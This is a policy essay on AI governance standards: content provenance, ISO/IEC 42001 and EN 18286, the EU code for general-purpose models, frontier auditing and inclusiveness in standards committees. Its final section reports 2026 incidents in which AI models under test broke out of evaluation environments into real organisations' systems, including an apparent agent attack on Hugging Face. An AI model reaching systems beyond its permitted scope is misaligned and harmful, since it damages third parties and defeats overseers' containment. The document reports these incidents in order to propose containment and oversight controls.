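ISO has been trying to make Content Credentials an international standard, ISO 22144. *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, explains that the draft went through ISO's fast track, in which a document from outside ISO goes straight to the enquiry ballot.

Progress on ISO 22144 has been slow. The draft was at the enquiry stage in January 2025, but ISO's *Authenticity of information* (2025), a project entry kept by the German standards institute DIN, now lists it as a committee draft, which is an earlier stage. This suggests the text went back for more work. Meanwhile, C2PA released version 2.3 of its own specification in February 2026. A second ISO project builds on ISO 22144 to extend Content Credentials to PDF files.

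ISO and IEC published a standard in this area in January 2025. ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025) sets out a framework for recording where media come from and whether anyone has altered them. ISO has already marked the standard for revision.

ITU, ISO and IEC work together in the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. In July 2025 it published a paper for policymakers and a map of existing standards on subjects including provenance and watermarking. The collaboration coordinates other groups' work and does not write a common standard, so it is mainly useful for showing where standards overlap or are missing.

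The largest gap in standards is for watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues found established interoperability standards only for signed metadata. A standards body could standardise the signpost, the way software queries a detector and the wording of the reply, while leaving the watermark to each developer. It probably shouldn't choose one watermark for everyone, because a single successful attack would then work against every company.

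### What a mark cannot prove

A mark gives evidence of where content came from, but not of whether it is true. An AI-generated diagram of an engine can be accurate, and a fraudster can support a false claim with an ordinary photograph of someone else's broken glass. Bontcheva and colleagues make the same distinction for visible labels, which show that AI was used but not whether the content can be trusted.

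The absence of a mark also does not show that a person made something. Article 50 covers open-source systems too, as the law firm William Fry notes, but someone running an open model on their own computer can often switch the marking off. Suppose half of the 10,000 AI images in the earlier example come from unmarked models. The detector would then find 4,750 of the marked images and flag about 50 of the unmarked ones by chance. It would miss the other 5,200 AI images and still wrongly flag 9,900 real photographs.

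The accountant should therefore treat a valid AI mark as a good reason to question the claim, but she should not pay a claim just because the mark is missing. She could also accept only photographs that the customer takes in the company's own app, which signs each one as the camera records it. The fraudster could still point the camera at a picture on a screen, but he could no longer just email her a screenshot.

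## Showing that a standard has been met

An accountant can use free software to check a signed photograph herself, but she can't check whether a developer manages the risks of its AI model as it claims to. Someone else has to do that, and how far she should trust the result depends on who checked and what the company let them see.

### Four forms of proof

In the fraud case, the developer reported that 14 of 400 accounts staff approved a false payment order when the model's filters were on. That is 3.5 per cent, below the limit of 5 per cent. The developer could back up this figure with a self-declaration, a certificate for its management system or an audit of the figure itself. A public authority could also inspect the developer.

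| Form of proof | Who checks | What they see | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | Whatever it decides to examine | The company takes responsibility for the claim |
| Certification of a management system | A certifier hired by the company | Procedures, staff interviews and a sample of records | The company organises its work as the standard requires |
| Audit of a particular claim | An outside auditor, usually hired by the company | The evidence for the claim and sometimes the model | The evidence supports the claim, within stated limits |
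| Inspection | A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | The authority found no breach in what it examined |

A provider's declaration that its own system meets a standard is more credible than an advertisement when the law punishes false declarations. The AI Act relies on such declarations for most of the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider checks its own system against the Act and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to review the system before it goes on sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need outside review, and a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can avoid it.

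A certifier would check that the fraud developer has a procedure for setting limits before it tests, and that a named officer approves each release. It would not test the system itself by sending payment orders. An auditor checking the 3.5 per cent figure might repeat the test on another 400 people, and should confirm that customers get the same filters as the testers did.

An authority has the advantage that the company can't choose its inspector or limit the inspector's questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training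 data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the documents are not enough, the Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model.

The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but the depth of the check can change the order. An authority that reads a few documents may learn less than an auditor who spends a month examining the model.

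### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls for areas such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

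It also sets its own risk criteria, so the fraud developer could earn the same certificate with a tolerance of €15m or €500m.

A certifier first reads the organisation's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check at least once a year. Certifiers work from samples, so they can miss a good deal. If a developer released 40 updates in a year and skipped a required test on four of them, a certifier who checked five updates at random would have a 57 per cent chance of missing all four.

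ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the certifiers. It adds requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how much time they need to the general rules for certifying management systems, which already bar a certifier from auditing a system it recently helped to design. Customers rely on the certifier to check the company and on a national accreditation body to check that the certifier follows these rules, but neither the company nor the bodies checking it have to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

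ISO/IEC 42007, the draft guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes, covers more than management systems. A scheme sets out what the assessor examines, against which requirements, by what method, and how long the result stays valid. A scheme for the fraud model might require an accredited laboratory to repeat the payment test after every major update and withdraw the certificate if more than 5 per cent of staff approved the payment. ISO/IEC 42007 would help someone design that scheme, but it would not provide the test or the 5 per cent threshold.

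### Reading a certificate

Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers; Q Business, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents; Textract, which reads scanned pages; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

The scope is a list of four services, so a buyer should first check whether hers is included. The certificate does not cover any other Amazon product, even one built by the same engineers. For the listed services, it means that Amazon's way of managing them met the standard when the certifier assessed it.

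Amazon's certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon runs the service, so it provides little information about any model available there. Two customers may use Bedrock to run models from different developers, one well protected against misuse and the other easy to use for fraud, and both customers can point to the same certificate. The certificate does not include a success rate for attacks, a level of remaining risk or a decision that any model was safe to release.

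Anthropic announced its own accredited certificate in January 2025. Because Anthropic trains frontier models, its certificate comes closer to covering the decisions that matter for safety. But it too covers how the company manages its work, not whether a model is safe. Both companies obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so their certifiers had no final AI-specific rules to follow.

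A certificate is still useful to a buyer who would otherwise know nothing. It shows that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and keeps records, which an auditor or inspector will need later.

### EN 18286, from request to legal effect

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures the product complies with the law. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that it asked for a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office warned of this mismatch in May 2024, five months after ISO and IEC published their standard.

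The new standard, EN 18286, took more than four years from the first draft of the request to legal effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The Commission releases a first draft of its request |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts the request, which CEN and CENELEC accept |
| August 2025 | The planned completion date for the standards passes |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
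| End of October 2025 | The public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, opens |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286:2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the standard |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission made its request before the Act was final, so the committee had to start on standards for requirements that could still change. By April 2025, CEN-CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

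CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the October 2025 measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and working groups would then give final comments. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could also skip the national members' formal vote on the final text. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

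Skipping the vote saves time, but the decision leaves comments from the enquiry to be addressed in the next version of the standard. If a hospital pointed out a serious gap during the enquiry, companies could still follow the first version and receive its legal benefits until the second appeared. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. The risk seems acceptable for a standard on quality management, which can borrow from decades of practice in other industries. It is greater for a standard on AI risk, where outsiders are more likely to notice something the drafters missed.

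When CEN-CENELEC announced the finished standard in July, the Commission still had to review the text against the Act and cite it in the Official Journal, so the announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), was premature in saying that the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Arthur Cox, a provider that implements EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Smith had written only that the standard would "hopefully" have this effect.

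The presumption covers only Article 17. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has proper procedures for design, testing, documentation and so on. They won't presume that the software's rankings are accurate, that its training data are good enough or that a recruiter can overrule the rankings. The company must still show that it meets the other articles of the Act that cover those points.

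The EU's own watchdog has also criticized the process. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to improve transparency in the bodies that write these standards.

### The missing risk standard and the postponed duties

The most important companion to EN 18286 is prEN 18228, on AI risk management. It is meant to support Article 9 of the Act, which requires a risk management system for each high-risk system. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed prEN 18228 as under development in July, along with drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality. Arthur Cox's review of 2 December describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard under the Act and mentions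 no other citation.

Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include the risk management system required by Article 9. Unfortunately, a provider can now follow a cited standard for the quality management system as a whole but not yet for risk management, its most important part. The provider can use the draft risk management standard or ISO/IEC 23894 as a guide, but following either does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities.

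Without a change in the law, this would have become a problem on 2 August 2026, when the duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to start applying. That date was three weeks after CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 and more than ten weeks before its citation. The Commission had already proposed such a change in late 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the high-risk rules would apply only once harmonised standards and other support tools were in place. The proposal also set final dates after which the rules would apply even without those tools.

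The Omnibus dropped the link to standards and kept fixed dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a delay of a year. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards as a reason for the change, but also late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, so the standards bodies were only partly responsible.

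Companies could legally have complied without the standards. The argument for delay was about cost, since each provider would have had to work out the details itself and perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. This is a fair argument for a few months' grace, but delay also harms the people whom a biased hiring system rejects in the meantime. Fixed dates are better than the original proposal in one respect, because when the start of a duty depends on a standard, experts whose employers would prefer to avoid the duty have a reason to draft slowly.

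If prEN 18228 is ready by the end of 2026 and its citation takes three months, as EN 18286's did, providers under Annex III will have about eight months to adapt. Another delay as long as the one so far would take up all of that time.

### The code for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers the models that AI systems are built on. The Commission's FAQ lists the ten areas in its request: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern AI systems or their providers, and according to the FAQ, the standards focus on high-risk systems. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission has not requested any.

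The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills this gap for now. Independent experts drafted it with more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, so the fraud developer would need it only if the Commission designated its 70-billion-parameter model as one.

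The safety chapter's ten commitments apply throughout a model's life. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It adds safeguards and protects the model against theft. When it releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasons, and it then reports serious incidents within days.

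Much of this resembles a safety framework a company might write on its own, but the code adds some outside checks. A signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test its model. It can do without them if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

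The code also covers responsibility within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the relevant commitment separates four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The company must give the people who do these tasks enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the fraud case, the product manager who wants to release the voice feature might own the risk, but somebody else would have to check her work. The Commission's publication includes a checklist, which should help companies assign these responsibilities but could also encourage them to draw up an organisation chart and do nothing more.

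The first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It later signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content.

Signing works much as it does for the marking code. The AI Office will focus on whether a signatory keeps its commitments. The Commission may also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine, and a company that does not sign can expect more requests for information. But signing does not create a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the Omnibus confirms this and describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act.

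| Document | What it covers | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI | None by itself |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management by providers of high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management for high-risk systems | None while it is a draft |
| Code of Practice | General-purpose models | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |

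Signatories define the level of risk they will accept, as under ISO 31000, but the AI Office can challenge a lenient definition because it sees the framework and the model report. An ISO certifier has much less reason to challenge one, since its job is to check that a company has criteria and applies them.

### Auditing what developers claim

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes a much deeper check. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to unpublished company information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

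Most outside assessors currently work from public information and public products. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A favourable report may therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the contract prevented the evaluator from examining the worst problem.

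Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because harm can come from a model the company uses only internally or from poor protection against theft. They name four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

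AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 in the near term, in which the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and takes a broader view of the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

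In the fraud case, an auditor at the lowest level might confirm from the company's files that 14 of 400 people approved the payment. In a deeper audit, the auditor could go beyond the files and check the claim itself, for instance by finding out whether the developer had run the test six times and reported the best result.

Under the proposal, each finding would also state the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stopped being true. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, would get periodic reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor smaller changes. If the fraud developer retrained its model in July, the audit of the May version would no longer support its claims, although a three-year ISO certificate could remain valid.

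AEF-1 is a more modest step that evaluators can take now. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It is not a standard in ISO's sense, but it helps evaluators negotiate with developers. A small evaluator may not dare to refuse a contract that lets a large developer delay the evaluator's report, but refusing is easier if competing evaluators would refuse too.

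A law can create demand where such agreements cannot. Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo audits from 2028. The requirement will reach companies that would never volunteer, but some of them will want the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. It will therefore achieve little unless someone specifies how thorough the audit must be, and assurance levels are a promising way to do that.

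### The risk of box-ticking

An audit becomes a box-ticking exercise when the auditor checks that a document exists but not whether it works. The risk grows as a checklist becomes familiar. Companies learn which evidence auditors accept, consultants sell templates that contain it, and after a few years nearly every company passes.

Brundage and colleagues call this one of the most urgent problems for their own proposal. Their main remedy is to have auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods, define their own measures, and change the scope if they find something suspicious. That way, the fraud developer could not prepare for the test in advance.

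Giving auditors freedom makes their results harder to compare, however. A sensible compromise would be for all auditors to carry out the same core checks, spend part of their time on whatever else they think is worth pursuing, and report the two parts separately. Capability testers already combine benchmarks with red teaming for much the same reason.

Auditors also need someone to check them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did bad work. This system would be stronger than ordinary ISO accreditation if the body's staff sometimes repeated an audit instead of only reading the auditor's file.

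### Who pays the auditor

The harder problem is that in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of €1m a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If a critical report would send the developer to a rival, honesty would cost the auditor €5m. Softening the report would cost it €20m in penalties and lost business if anyone found out, but the chance of that is only 10 per cent, so the expected cost is €2m. The auditor therefore has a financial incentive to soften the report. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a system should not depend on that.

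| Remedy | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of softening the report | Cost of an honest critical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | €2m | €5m |
| An oversight body repeats some audits | 30% | €6m | €5m |
| An authority appoints the auditor for a fixed term | 10% | €2m | Close to zero |

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would require a waiting period before people move between jobs at auditors and developers, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures help, but disclosure alone changes little in the table, since the auditor still loses the client. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

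The most direct solution would be for a public authority to collect a fee from every developer and appoint the auditors from an accredited list. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could not dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news. Insurers could also press for thorough audits, because an insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if the audit misses a fault. They would have this incentive only for harms that lead to a claim, and many victims of payment fraud will never know which model wrote the message that deceived them.

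Strict independence rules would also make auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those have worked for a developer or hope to. A two-year waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates. Several of the paper's own contributors could gain from a larger market for audits, because some work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, and the lead author works for AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing. Their diagnosis may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a good reason to let a public authority, rather than the auditors, decide what counts as independent.

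## Where voluntary standards fall short for frontier AI

An auditor can check a developer against a standard only if the standard exists and the developer gives the auditor access. For frontier AI, one or both of these conditions are often unmet. Committees take years to write a standard, and the people it should protect may have little say in it. Once it is published, companies can ignore it because standards bodies cannot force anyone to comply.

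The fullest evidence on these limits comes from 50 interviews in Roberts and Ziosi's 2025 case study of fairness in large language models. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing organisations such as business consortia, and users of standards in companies and governments. The mix matters because standards writers have an interest in there being more standards, and one interviewee said that some of them see every problem as one for standards to solve.

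### What the interviews can show

Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees to cover as many viewpoints as possible. This is a good way to discover problems, but it cannot show how common each one is, and they do not claim that their findings hold for every area of AI.

Fairness is also unusually hard to standardise, because countries disagree about what it requires. The United States has a four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most favoured group. A tool that picks 50 per cent of male applicants and 41 per cent of female applicants would pass. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that follows this rule would be illegal in Britain. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias, TR 24027, avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

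Governments agree much more readily that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon, so this obstacle is smaller for some frontier risks, at least until somebody has to set a risk tolerance. The interviewees' comments about procedure should apply better to frontier risks, because an SC 42 draft on cyberattacks goes through the same ballots as one on bias.

### Three years in a fast-moving field

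METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while a standards committee works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 23 in 18 months and 512 in 36 months. If SC 42 registered a project when the best model could manage tasks that take a person one hour, the best model three years later could manage tasks that take a person about three months of full-time work.

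The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 71-fold | About 5,100-fold |
| Four months | About 23-fold | 512-fold |
| Seven months | About 6-fold | About 35-fold |

None of these figures can be trusted as a forecast for 2029. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But even at the slowest rate in the table, test tasks from the start of a project would be far too easy by the end.

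Many existing standards on bias assume a system that sorts people or things into classes, which makes them hard to apply to language models. A tester can count how many applicants a hiring tool accepts from each group, but a chatbot that writes a reference for each applicant produces no such simple outcome to count. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers sources of bias and ways to measure and treat it, but does not focus on language models.

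One option is to use ISO's faster procedures, such as the Publicly Available Specification and the fast track. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own practice approved. They also don't always save time, as the standard for Content Credentials took the fast track and later went back to an earlier stage.

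The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes a Commission plan to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. This would help a battery maker more than someone testing frontier models, since four years is still long enough for twelve doublings at the four-month rate. Other parts of the plan could matter more for AI. Companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet examined the proposal.

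The better reply is to confine standards to settled practice, which Roberts and Ziosi call the "trailing edge". A rule that a named person must approve each release will still make sense when models can handle much longer tasks, while a fixed set of 50 coding problems will not. ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s. This reply is convincing, but it leaves a good deal uncovered. A standard for a shipping container's dimensions and strength is enough to build and test one, but settled practice for frontier models does not include the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous.

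### The cost of being careful alone

Even a standard that arrives in time can put a company that follows it at a disadvantage if competitors ignore it. In the fraud case, the developer's safeguards cut the expected loss from €48m to €19.2m a year, saving outsiders €28.8m. Suppose the safeguards cost €20m a year and the developer has one competitor with a similar model. If neither company adds safeguards, each earns €100m a year. If only one adds them, €30m of its profit moves to the other, because the other's model refuses fewer requests.

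| Developer's yearly profit | Competitor adds safeguards | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds safeguards | €80m | €50m |
| Developer does not | €130m | €100m |

The developer earns €50m more by leaving the safeguards out, whatever its competitor does, even though the safeguards prevent more harm than they cost. If a law makes both companies add them, no customers switch between them and each company loses only €20m. But the law needs a large enough fine. If the authority catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed €100m to make complying more profitable.

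Anthropic faced this choice with its safety framework, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company gives up least by pausing when it is far ahead, so the commitment now applies mainly where it is easiest to keep. This is one decision by one company, but it fits the arithmetic closely. An ISO standard would not have prevented the decision, because Anthropic could have stopped following the standard even though it could not have rewritten it alone.

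Companies keep promises to publish documents more often than that example suggests. When Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, twelve companies had published one, and 31 organisations filed reports under the second version of the Hiroshima framework in its first four months. In both cases, others had made the same promise but not yet kept it. But publishing a document is easier than delaying a model, and the safety frameworks scored poorly.

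*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The commitments have the weakest design of the six, but Rost includes them because they govern the most capable systems. This has been less true in the EU since August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine providers of general-purpose models, but it remains largely true at the US federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

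A joint promise has an advantage over six separate ones because a company is more willing to bear the cost of safeguards if it believes its competitors are bearing it too. Outside auditors could give it reason to believe this, but only if they are thorough and someone publishes their findings. A signatory that saw a competitor cheating could complain, but no court would enforce the accord.

The interviewees thought that regulation could increase adoption of formal standards by referring to them, as the AI Act does. They saw certification as a less promising route, because language models change so often that a model's certificate might lose its value soon after issue. Certifying the organisation instead would avoid this problem but provide less information about the model. Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents from consortia, government institutes and standards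 bodies. Legal recognition would help here too, because companies would know which document to read first.

### Who takes part

Roberts and Ziosi report that SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and that one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had seen. But civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies, and people from poorer countries still play too small a part because participating takes money and time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is over half of a 36-month project.

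Delegations from richer countries are larger and more active, while members from the Global South often abstain. Abstentions do not count in an ISO enquiry ballot, so they make a draft easier to block. If all 45 participating countries vote and nobody else does, blocking the draft takes 12 reasoned objections, but only eight if 15 of those countries abstain.

Large technology companies can devote more resources to standards work than civil society groups can. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in". A multinational can also place employees on several national committees and so influence several votes, even though each country has only one.

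Some frontier developers hardly take part in standards work, and interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. They thought newer developers had no tradition of this work and little reason to learn it, because their models, unlike the internet, can function without common standards. These developers preferred to work with newer organisations that move faster. This may be changing, since the developers' own Frontier Model Forum has endorsed INCITS 594. Their greater participation would give the committees knowledge they lack, but it would also strengthen the side that already has the most time and money.

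China's influence is growing in a different way, as it offers finished texts in addition to its large number of registered experts. 王 and 曹 report that China has published translations of 15 of its national AI standards and plans to adapt another 78 for international use. China's market regulator says that the EU has adopted an international data quality standard whose drafting China led, and that the standard will be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European rules. This prediction seems premature, because adoption in Europe does not create a presumption of conformity, and in December Arthur Cox named EN 18286 as the first standard that the Commission had published in support of the AI Act.

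Widening participation makes a committee fairer but may also slow it down, unless newcomers have the money to attend regularly and someone to teach them the procedure. Interviewees said that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South. Such grants are rare at present.

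### The inquiry into Europe's AI committee

The dispute about participation has reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. According to the Ombudsman, the organisation objected that nobody publishes the names of the committee's members, the interests they represent or the minutes of their meetings, and that big technology companies predominate on the committee. The inquiry, opened in September 2025, looked at how the Commission addresses these concerns, because the Commission requests the standards and gives them legal effect.

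The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official figures on who the experts work for. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, and some had access to its online folders, but these show only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defended a central role for industry, on the grounds that the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

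The number of experts from each group is weak evidence of a committee's balance, because some experts can put in far more hours than others. Suppose 45 of 100 experts come from industry and spend 20 hours a week on the committee, while the other 55 spend five. Industry then supplies 900 of the 1,175 hours, or 77 per cent. Experts counted as independent may also include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for consultants to name the clients they represent.

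The Commission's case for confidentiality was mainly legal. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This may be a fair reading of the ruling, but it means that outsiders can read a standard only once it is part of EU law, after the discussion that shaped it has ended.

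The Commission pointed to several safeguards. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after its citation. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. EU grants also pay for some outside participation. They average €1.37m a year for a consumer organisation, €833,000 for an environmental one, €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation and €1.65m for an association of small businesses. These sums cover work on all standards, not only those for AI. The funding has given the small-business association some influence, since it chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

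In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Teresa Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it had done to include more people. She was not satisfied on transparency, and noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission can legally require more openness.

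On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the request came six weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect. But the request could still improve later standards, including the one on risk management. Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would be an easy first step, because it would reveal nothing about a draft's text. The Commission's proposed reform of European standards would also add transparency duties and require standards bodies to ensure wider participation.

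### When tests reached real organisations

Even if an inclusive committee wrote a good standard, it would have no power over a developer that broke the rules. Rost uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can see what an organisation does, the organisation has to justify itself before a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. A standard can provide much of the visibility and some of the justification, but it cannot impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, can order changes to a device's labelling, issue recalls and withdraw an authorisation. ISO cannot do any of this, nor can it demand access to a model, stop its release or fine its developer.

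The difference became important in 2026, when models under test got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

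A shared standard for test environments might have prevented some of this, and it could have shortened the delays.

| Failure | What a standard could require | What needs an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Models can reach real systems from the test | Someone who did not build the environment checks its isolation before each test | Inspecting a developer that claims to make this check |
| The developer does not notice | Alarms on outgoing connections, with an automatic stop | Obtaining the logs against the developer's wishes |
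| The affected organisation hears late | A deadline for warning it | Penalising a developer that misses the deadline |
| Testing continues with the same fault | Written conditions for a restart | Ordering the developer to stop |

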